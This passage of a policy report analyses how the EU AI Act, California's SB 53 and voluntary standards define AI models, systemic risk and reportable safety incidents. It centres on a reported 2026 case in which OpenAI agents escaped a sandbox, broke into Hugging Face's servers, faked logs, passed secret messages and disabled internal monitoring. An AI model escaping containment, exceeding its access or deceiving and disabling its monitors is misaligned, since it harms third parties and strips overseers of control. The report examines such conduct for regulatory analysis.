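| Lobby camera | Save passengers time | The separate sensor still works | Probably not |
| The same lobby camera | Prevent injuries | The separate sensor still works | Yes, under the function test |
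| Music recommender in a toy | Entertain | A child hears a dull song | No |

The camera's maker could take it out of the high-risk class by rewriting the brochure and manual, without changing the software. This is a weakness, though it would be worse if the failure test had been removed. It gives companies a reason to describe protective features as conveniences and to argue that some other part would prevent harm if the feature broke.

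On its page about regulated products, the Commission still quotes the old wording but already uses the provider's intended purpose to decide what counts as a safety function. The amendment may therefore not change how officials treat many products. However, the Court must apply a definition passed by legislators, while it could have rejected the same reading if it had appeared only in guidelines.

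### The 10^25 threshold, a definition that lags

The Commission could change the 10^25 threshold much more easily than legislators could rewrite "safety component", but the threshold was still the same in September 2026. In 2024 the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months.

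The threshold stays fixed while the best models improve, so as more models meet it, the presumption that each is among the most advanced becomes less plausible. Providers whose models have fallen behind would each have to contest that presumption separately.

Bertuzzi wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, had at least done preparatory work, publishing six reports in October 2025 on how to classify general-purpose models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) summarises the reports, which cover compute thresholds, a model's reach and ways to identify high-impact capabilities, among other subjects.

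LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 in which the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026. By May, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

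It isn't obvious whether the 10^25 threshold should be raised or lowered. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission must consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it makes large training runs cheaper and ordinary models start to exceed 10^25. But better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computation, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold unless it is lowered. Changing a single threshold can't solve both problems, but the Commission has mentioned that it could introduce additional thresholds, which might address both.

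Raising the threshold would end the automatic safety duties for some models that can do everything that worried legislators in 2024. Leaving it unchanged spreads the Commission's attention over a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Companies plan training runs well ahead and want to know which rules will apply. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", but the Commission itself initially judges when that is, so governments that disagree have little basis for challenging its judgment.

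The Commission could fill some of these gaps by designating individual models. Its overview of the obligations does not name any designated models. Claims that it has designated a particular model should be treated as unconfirmed unless they cite a Commission decision.

### Are in-house models "placed on the market"?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, so it is unclear what the Act requires of a company that keeps a model to itself. Andrš argues that companies can't assume such a model is out of scope.

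The Act's wording mostly favours companies that let only their own staff use a model. "Placing on the market" means first making a model available on the Union market, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uses a model only internally has not obviously supplied it to anyone. For AI systems, which are complete products built around a model, the Act has a second trigger, "putting into service", which expressly includes supply "for own use in the Union". The Act has no such trigger for models, and a judge could infer that legislators left it out on purpose.

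The context better supports the other side. Under recital 97, a company's own model is exempt from the duties if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties, and people's rights are not affected. This exception would hardly be necessary if in-house models never counted as placed on the market. The recital also excludes models with systemic risk from the exception, and these should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital can't create a duty by itself, and Larkfield could reply that a company must be a provider before any duties are "relevant".

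The Commission's guidelines follow the recital, and treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to what it offers others or that affect people's rights in the Union. The law firm Weil's guide, *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, gives two examples. If a financial company's staff use an in-house model to work out investment recommendations for clients, the model counts as placed on the market even though no client uses it directly. A model that helps another company's employees draft internal reports doesn't count.

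The hard cases lie between these. Suppose Larkfield keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it to write code for the model it sells. Larkfield could say the in-house model isn't essential, because its engineers could have written the code themselves, but more slowly. Officials could answer that without the in-house model, Larkfield would have had no product to sell that year. The guidelines' test depends on the meaning of "essential", and both readings are reasonable here.

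Larkfield could also rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Pistillo (2025) examines this objection in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and sets out four ways of reading Article 2(1) so that the Act covers internal deployment. In its summary of the memorandum, Apollo reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, whether internal or external. On that reading, the exclusion would cover training a model but not using the finished model for everyday work. Apollo is more confident that the Act covers internal deployment of AI systems than of general-purpose models, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market" for models.

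Legislators wanted the Act to protect public safety, and a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that such a model can harm outsiders. Andrš also points to the growing use of internal AI systems to develop their own successors, which could happen entirely out of public view. But the Act regulates the Union's market, and a model used only by engineers in California has little connection with that market.

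The law's context and purpose seem to support covering in-house models with systemic risk, but its wording seems to offer only weak support. Although the Court can read an unclear phrase broadly, it may well decide that extending "placing on the market" to a model that nobody outside the company has received should be left to legislators.

### What happens to a company that gets a definition wrong

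Providers of general-purpose models already had duties under these definitions before 2 August 2026, but the Commission has only been able to penalise them for ignoring those duties since that date. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. They can also fine a provider or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

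The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million. With a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3 per cent would be €6 million.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is punishable by itself. A provider that considers its model below the 10^25 threshold therefore risks a penalty if it declines to show officials its calculations. A company that denies being a provider at all might also contest the request, so the dispute over in-house models could start well before anyone proposes a fine.

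The Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It may also lack the staff to do much more than this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Under Recital 29 of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, but the recital does not set a number.

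Officials can't examine a model they don't know about. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who was responsible for the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has since opened a complaints channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches. The confidential channel probably matters most for in-house models, which have no customers to complain about them.

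A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Such a challenge may produce the first authoritative interpretation of "placing on the market" if the Commission fines a company over a model it never released and the company argues that the Act did not apply to it.

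## What counts as an AI safety incident under American state law?

In Europe, the break-in at Hugging Face raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. California's SB 53 covers such a model if it is large enough, and requires the developer to tell the state about any "critical safety incident" involving it. Yet state officials concluded that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold.

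California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes statutes in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that SB 53 inspired the other two. Each statute applies only its own definitions, so an event that a developer doesn't have to report in California may still be reportable in New York or Illinois.

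### Which models and companies the law covers

A "frontier model" in SB 53 is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". These phrases are about as vague as their counterparts in the EU Act, but they probably matter less because few companies would train a narrow model with that many operations.

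California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and it is part of the definition, not a presumption that a developer can contest. A mediocre model above the threshold is therefore still a frontier model, while one that matches the world's best after 9 × 10^25 operations is not. Researchers use "frontier model" more loosely, for whichever models are currently the most capable. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Larkfield's model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would need about nine times as much computation to count as a frontier model in California.

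A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The law firm O'Melveny describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less revenue has the same reporting duty but seems to risk much less by ignoring it.

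None of these definitions requires the model to have been released. The statute has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to third parties, and uses it for other duties, such as publishing a transparency report. The state's incident form must ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California's legislators thus addressed internal use explicitly in the statute, while EU legislators left it to a recital and guidelines.

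By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only make recommendations to the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself. The required review covers the terms that determine who has to report, but leaves out "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine what they have to report. What to report turned out to be the more urgent question in 2026.

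### What makes a risk catastrophic

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. Either more than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. This harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

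- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" mean that smaller harms can't be added together. If a model working unsupervised committed 300 separate thefts of $5 million each, the victims would lose $1.5 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. However, "property" includes intangible property, so a company can count damage to its data or software as well as to its buildings.

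The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so developers cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

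Legislators used this definition for both planning and incident reporting. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. High figures are reasonable for planning because companies use them to identify which disasters to consider in advance. But legislators also included "catastrophic risk" in the definition of a critical safety incident, so the same figures help determine whether the state learns of an event that has already happened.

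### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 says that "critical safety incident" *means* any of four things, so an event outside the list does not count, however alarming it is:

- **Weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, or modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
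- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A frontier developer must report such an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

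The list produces some odd results. If someone stole a copy of all the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the weights clause unless somebody got hurt. A model's escape from its developer's control is a critical safety incident if the model breaks a technician's wrist, but not if it does $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, unless it also deceived its developer in the way the deception clause describes. The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm.

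### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

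Neither remark explains which clauses the office considered or why they did not apply. The table instead applies the statute's wording to the public facts, on the assumption that at least one of the models exceeded 10^26 operations.

| Clause | What it requires | What happened in July | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tampering or theft that causes death or bodily injury | No reported injury | No |
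| Catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale | No |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception | Deceiving the developer, outside a matching evaluation, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Signs of deception, with room for argument about the rest | Arguable |

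The weights clause is the easiest to rule out, because it applies only if somebody got hurt.

The catastrophe clause comes closer to covering the break-in. Models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the conduct fits two of the three items in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm was not large enough. A risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage has not materialised until harm on that scale occurs. Those figures apply even though the clause refers only to "harm" and doesn't repeat them, because they are part of the definition of "catastrophic risk".

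The legal and everyday meanings differ most visibly in the loss-of-control clause. Anyone describing the July events in ordinary English would say that OpenAI lost control of its models. The statute doesn't define "loss of control", so the phrase presumably keeps that ordinary sense. But the clause also requires death or bodily injury, and without either, the incident isn't reportable under it.

### Did the models deceive OpenAI in the relevant sense?

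The deception clause is harder to apply, and news coverage tended to oversimplify the question. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first claim omits the deception clause, which requires no harm, and the second is broader than the law's text.

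SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior". In context, "this behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so on that reading the exclusion would not apply.

OpenAI could answer that a model in a hacking test is meant to get around security measures, and that getting around OpenAI's own measures is the same kind of behavior. This reading would stretch the law's wording, but not absurdly. It would also let a developer avoid reporting a good deal of real deception just because it happened during a test of something related.

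There is also some evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI. Mission Local, citing an independent report by the research nonprofit METR, writes that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor its agents, falsifying them looks like a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring.

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute doesn't give a baseline for the increase. The natural one is what people believed about the model's risk before the incident, and by that standard the case for meeting the requirement is fairly strong. Models that could break into another company unsupervised and hide what they were doing seem more likely to cause a billion-dollar cyberattack than models that nobody had seen do either. However, the actual harm was far smaller,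 and one can argue that a break-in at a single technology company, apparently to get the answers to a test, is weak evidence about the risk of disasters on that scale.

The text clearly supports the state's conclusion on three of the clauses, but on the deception clause the conclusion is defensible rather than obvious. Timing may explain part of this, since METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their report in late August, after Snow had spoken. The statute lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but it has no similar procedure for an incident the developer never reported.

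A later discovery may fit the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported finding that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations could not apply, but the clause would still require deception and an increased catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report about them, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incident reports each year.

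Legislators seem to have had the same difficulty. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI describes as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

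The harm requirements kept the July break-in from qualifying as an incident under three of the clauses, and would have done so even if OpenAI had released the models months earlier, so the stage of development was probably not the main gap. SB 53 covers incidents involving unreleased models, and someone who has only begun training a frontier model is already a frontier developer. The law may still miss a model in training that hasn't yet passed 10^26 operations, because its definition of a frontier model refers to one that "was trained" with more than that.

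OpenAI's wording would matter more here than its point about training. It describes a type of conduct that *could* succeed, and doesn't require injury, a billion dollars in damage or even a completed break-in. The Hugging Face incident would plainly qualify.

The wording is also narrow in a way that suits OpenAI, because it covers only harm to third parties. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that swarms of experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Under OpenAI's wording, an attack that stayed inside the company would apparently not be a serious incident. Agents disabling the company's monitoring would not be one either, although a regulator might well consider that more worrying. Agents that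 took over a public website without touching private data might also not count, because the conduct must threaten confidential information.

Another objection to proposals of this kind is that they protect the companies making them. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that monitoring duties would cost newer developers proportionally more and give OpenAI a "moat", though he accepts that the protections may be necessary. The strength of this objection depends on which defined term legislators use for the new duty. If the duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt. Even if it applies to every "frontier developer", it leaves out anyone who isn't training at the 10^26 scale.

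### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

SB 53 was California's second attempt. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, it would have required frontier companies to work out whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to have outside auditors check their safety practices every year, and to keep a way to shut their models down. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security".

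After software agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He didn't say which pathway he meant, so his claim is hard to assess. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, mentions cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and "automated crime", but this doesn't settle the question. Hugging Face's servers are not obviously critical infrastructure, though the break-in could reasonably count as automated crime. Wiener was also running for Congress, which gave him reason to defend both SB 1047 and SB 53. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

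Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, makes the more modest claim that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to take further measures against losses of control. Audits could have helped even if the July break-in didn't meet any definition in the bill, because an auditor checks a company's practices before anything goes wrong. As it was, OpenAI decided whether to admit outside investigators and on what terms. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

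### The attorney general's lawsuit

State attorneys general didn't need a critical safety incident to act. On 3 August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI account for the break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter, quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they told the company to keep everything relating to the intrusion and warned that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena. Its investigators were asking whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

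California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes the Unfair Competition Law as a law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and pay civil penalties.

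A case under the Unfair Competition Law can also rest on breaches of other statutes, because the law covers "unlawful" practices. So SB 53 could still be relevant, perhaps through its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the complaint's opening pages focus on unsafe testing and misleading assurances, and contain no allegation that OpenAI failed to file an incident report, which is consistent with the state's position in August.

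OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also pointed to technical and independent reports it had published and safeguards it had strengthened.

The older laws cover some incidents that SB 53's definition leaves out, because a court can use them to penalise a company and change how it operates without deciding whether anything was a "critical safety incident". But they don't require a company to report accidents to anyone. The attorney general can use them only after learning of a problem, and he learned of this one because OpenAI and Hugging Face announced it.

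Even then, details were hard to get. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. But according to the complaint, OpenAI did admit to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

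A report under SB 53 might have given the state little information about the July break-in beyond what was public. The form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI also announced the break-in within days of Hugging Face's announcement. The reporting duty would matter more for the other losses of control, which OpenAI might never have announced.

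### How much harm should a reportable incident require?

Deaths and injuries are fairly easy to verify, and a developer that must report only these knows what the law requires. Officials also receive few reports, nearly all of them serious. If every escape from a test environment were reportable, officials could miss a dangerous incident among many trivial ones, such as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. A company might also test its models less aggressively if it had to report each surprise to the state, and so learn less about what the models can do.

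SB 53's definitions are less certain than they first seem. Adding up the damage from a cyberattack takes time, so a developer may not know for months whether the total exceeds $1 billion. The deception clause contains no figure, and its phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves plenty of room for disagreement. SB 53 is therefore clear about injuries but much less clear about events like the one in July.

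The number of reports also looks manageable. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control a year, roughly the total OpenAI admitted to, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 400 short forms a year, a little more than one a day. The number might grow quickly as companies run more agents, but legislators could then limit reports to certain conduct, such as entering another organisation's systems or disabling the developer's monitoring.

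The main argument against a high threshold is that officials don't learn of near misses. A model escape that happens to do little damage can reveal the same weakness as one that does a great deal, and officials who hear about the first have a chance to prevent the second. This matters particularly for SB 53, which legislators wrote largely to gather information. Its findings state that timely reports let the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". Singer and colleagues likewise describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and write that California will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. If most of that evidence comes only after people have been hurt, much of it will be too late to be useful.

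A high threshold also distorts the evidence that reaches the public. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers' silence didn't show they had none. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes its accidents looks more dangerous than one that hides them, and gives prosecutors material to use against it. Requiring companies to report near misses confidentially would at least put both in the same position with the state.

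These considerations favour keeping the figures of 50 people and $1 billion for planning, so that developers know which disasters to prepare for, and defining reportable incidents mainly by what the model did. Choosing which conduct to include would be hard. OpenAI's August wording covers the accident that had just embarrassed the company, and a list based on the accidents of 2026 could easily miss those of 2028. The Department of Technology might catch such omissions in its yearly review if the Legislature added "critical safety incident" to the definitions the department has to examine.

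## How do voluntary standards and codes become binding?

California's legislators wrote the definition of "critical safety incident", but much of the other vocabulary in AI companies' safety documents comes from organisations that can't pass laws. These include the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. Some of the vocabulary comes from the companies themselves. These texts are voluntary by default, but a statute, a contract or a regulator can attach consequences to them, so a company may owe duties under wording that no legislature voted on.

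### Definitions without legal force

NIST's main guidance on AI is its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a NIST slide presentation of that guidance, describes it as a "voluntary resource" for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. *Framing Risk* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, states that those consequences can be positive, negative or both.

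NIST's framework takes its definitions of "safe", "reliability" and "accuracy" from a technical specification that ISO publishes with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Under that specification, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The phrase "under defined conditions" limits the term considerably, because a system can meet the definition and still hurt someone in a situation those conditions don't cover.

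NIST has also compiled a glossary of trustworthy AI to promote shared understanding and better communication among people who put frameworks like its own into practice (NIST, 2023). The agency released it as a beta spreadsheet, with a final version to follow, according to NIST's *Glossary* page. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology nonetheless takes every definition in its own AI glossary from NIST's unless it notes otherwise.

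A narrower NIST publication, AI 100-2, covers attacks on machine learning. Its 2025 edition classifies them into types such as evasion, where an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data. The US military's AI lexicon, on ai.mil, cites the 2023 edition. The lexicon also gives three meanings for "agent": a program acting for a person or organisation, the model in a reinforcement learning process, and a program that uses a language model and external tools to perform complex tasks. Listing several meanings is reasonable in a reference work, whose readers can pick the one that fits, but if a statute did the same, companies would have to guess which programs it covered.

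ISO and the IEC publish their basic AI vocabulary as ISO/IEC 22989. Its definitions apply "for the purposes of this document", much as the AI Act's apply for the purposes of the Regulation. The standard defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, such as a system, a process or data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the idea of representing something external fits today's large language models poorly, since it isn't obvious what they are models of.

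Sun and colleagues examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic records. They found that most legal and standards definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" derive from work by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and that successive OECD revisions made the distinction between the two less clear. This matters because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, a company that adds a content filter to somebody else's model has presumably built a system without changing the model.

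### Statutes, contracts and harmonised standards

Under SB 53, a guidance document could become binding on a company that chooses to follow it. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents at least substantially equivalent to California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document instead of California's reporting rules.

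A developer that declares it will follow a federal guidance document counts as complying with the corresponding rules in California's SB 53 as long as it meets the document's standards. If it falls short, it violates SB 53, even if the guidance is purely advisory elsewhere. The developer can revoke its declaration, but it then has to follow California's rules again.

A contract can also make a standard binding, without legislation. The Pentagon requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of computer security requirements. NIST has no authority over a company that makes aircraft parts, but the company accepts those requirements when it signs. A hospital could likewise make Larkfield follow the AI Risk Management Framework as a condition of buying its model. However, NIST designed the framework for flexible use, so a clause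 that merely says "follow it" would be hard to violate, and the hospital would do better to list the tests it wants.

Both routes raise the question of which edition applies. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. If the hospital's contract names version 1.0, Larkfield's duties stay the same, but the guidance may become outdated. If it names "the latest version", NIST's staff can change what Larkfield owes the hospital without either party's consent. Legislators face the same choice, but citing the latest version in a law also lets an outside body change part of that law.

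In the EU, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a harmonised standard, then publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal*. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, anyone who follows the published standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then show that their own method meets those requirements. Many will find it cheaper to treat the standard as compulsory.

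This route was behind schedule in 2026. In Recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union cited the "delayed preparation of standards" for high-risk systems as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Those standards were supposed to give providers technical solutions for meeting their duties. A company can prepare by following a draft standard, but doing so does not give it a presumption of conformity.

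### Two definitions of risk and one hiring tool

A company that follows a respected standard may still be measuring something different from what the law requires. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". NIST's definition, adapted from ISO's, falls between the two because it includes effects on people but also allows for good effects.

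Suppose a retailer builds its own tool to sort applications for 200 shop manager jobs. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Of the 10,000 applicants, 5,000 are qualified. The tool has learned to mark down anyone with a career gap of a year or more.

| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long career gap | 4,500 | 3,600 (80%) | 900 |
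| Long career gap | 500 | 100 (20%) | 400 |

The retailer's objective is to fill 200 jobs with qualified people by the end of the month. Its shortlist has 3,700 qualified people. Without the bias it would have had 4,000, but the difference hardly affects the retailer's chance of filling the jobs. A manager who assesses the effect of uncertainty on that objective would rate the risk as low and approve the tool.

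Under the AI Act, the manager must instead consider the harm to applicants. The tool rejects 80 per cent of qualified people with a career gap, against 20 per cent of everyone else. If it had treated both groups alike, another 300 qualified people would have reached the shortlist and had a chance at a job. If most of the gaps come from looking after children, the tool may well discriminate against women. The harm is both likely and serious, so the same tool fails under the Act.

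ISO 31000 allows the retailer to reach the right answer, because it leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation. If the retailer made equal treatment an objective, the 300 rejections would count. A careful manager would also worry about lawsuits, but that risk may be small even when the harm is large, because rejected applicants rarely learn why a computer turned them down.

The opposite can also happen. A tool that treats all applicants equally but often breaks down might threaten the retailer's deadline without harming any applicant. It would be a serious risk under the ISO definition and a minor one under the Act. An auditor's finding that a company manages "risk" well is therefore of limited use unless readers know which definition the auditor applied and whose objectives counted.

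### The Code of Practice and its named risks

For general-purpose models, the EU has a faster substitute for harmonised standards, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the chairs' statement in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk (web copy from the Future of Life Institute).

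The Act's definition of systemic risk names no particular danger, which makes it difficult to test a model for systemic risk. The Code lists specific dangers, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes as running from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must always consider the risks of such weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks that their model might pose.

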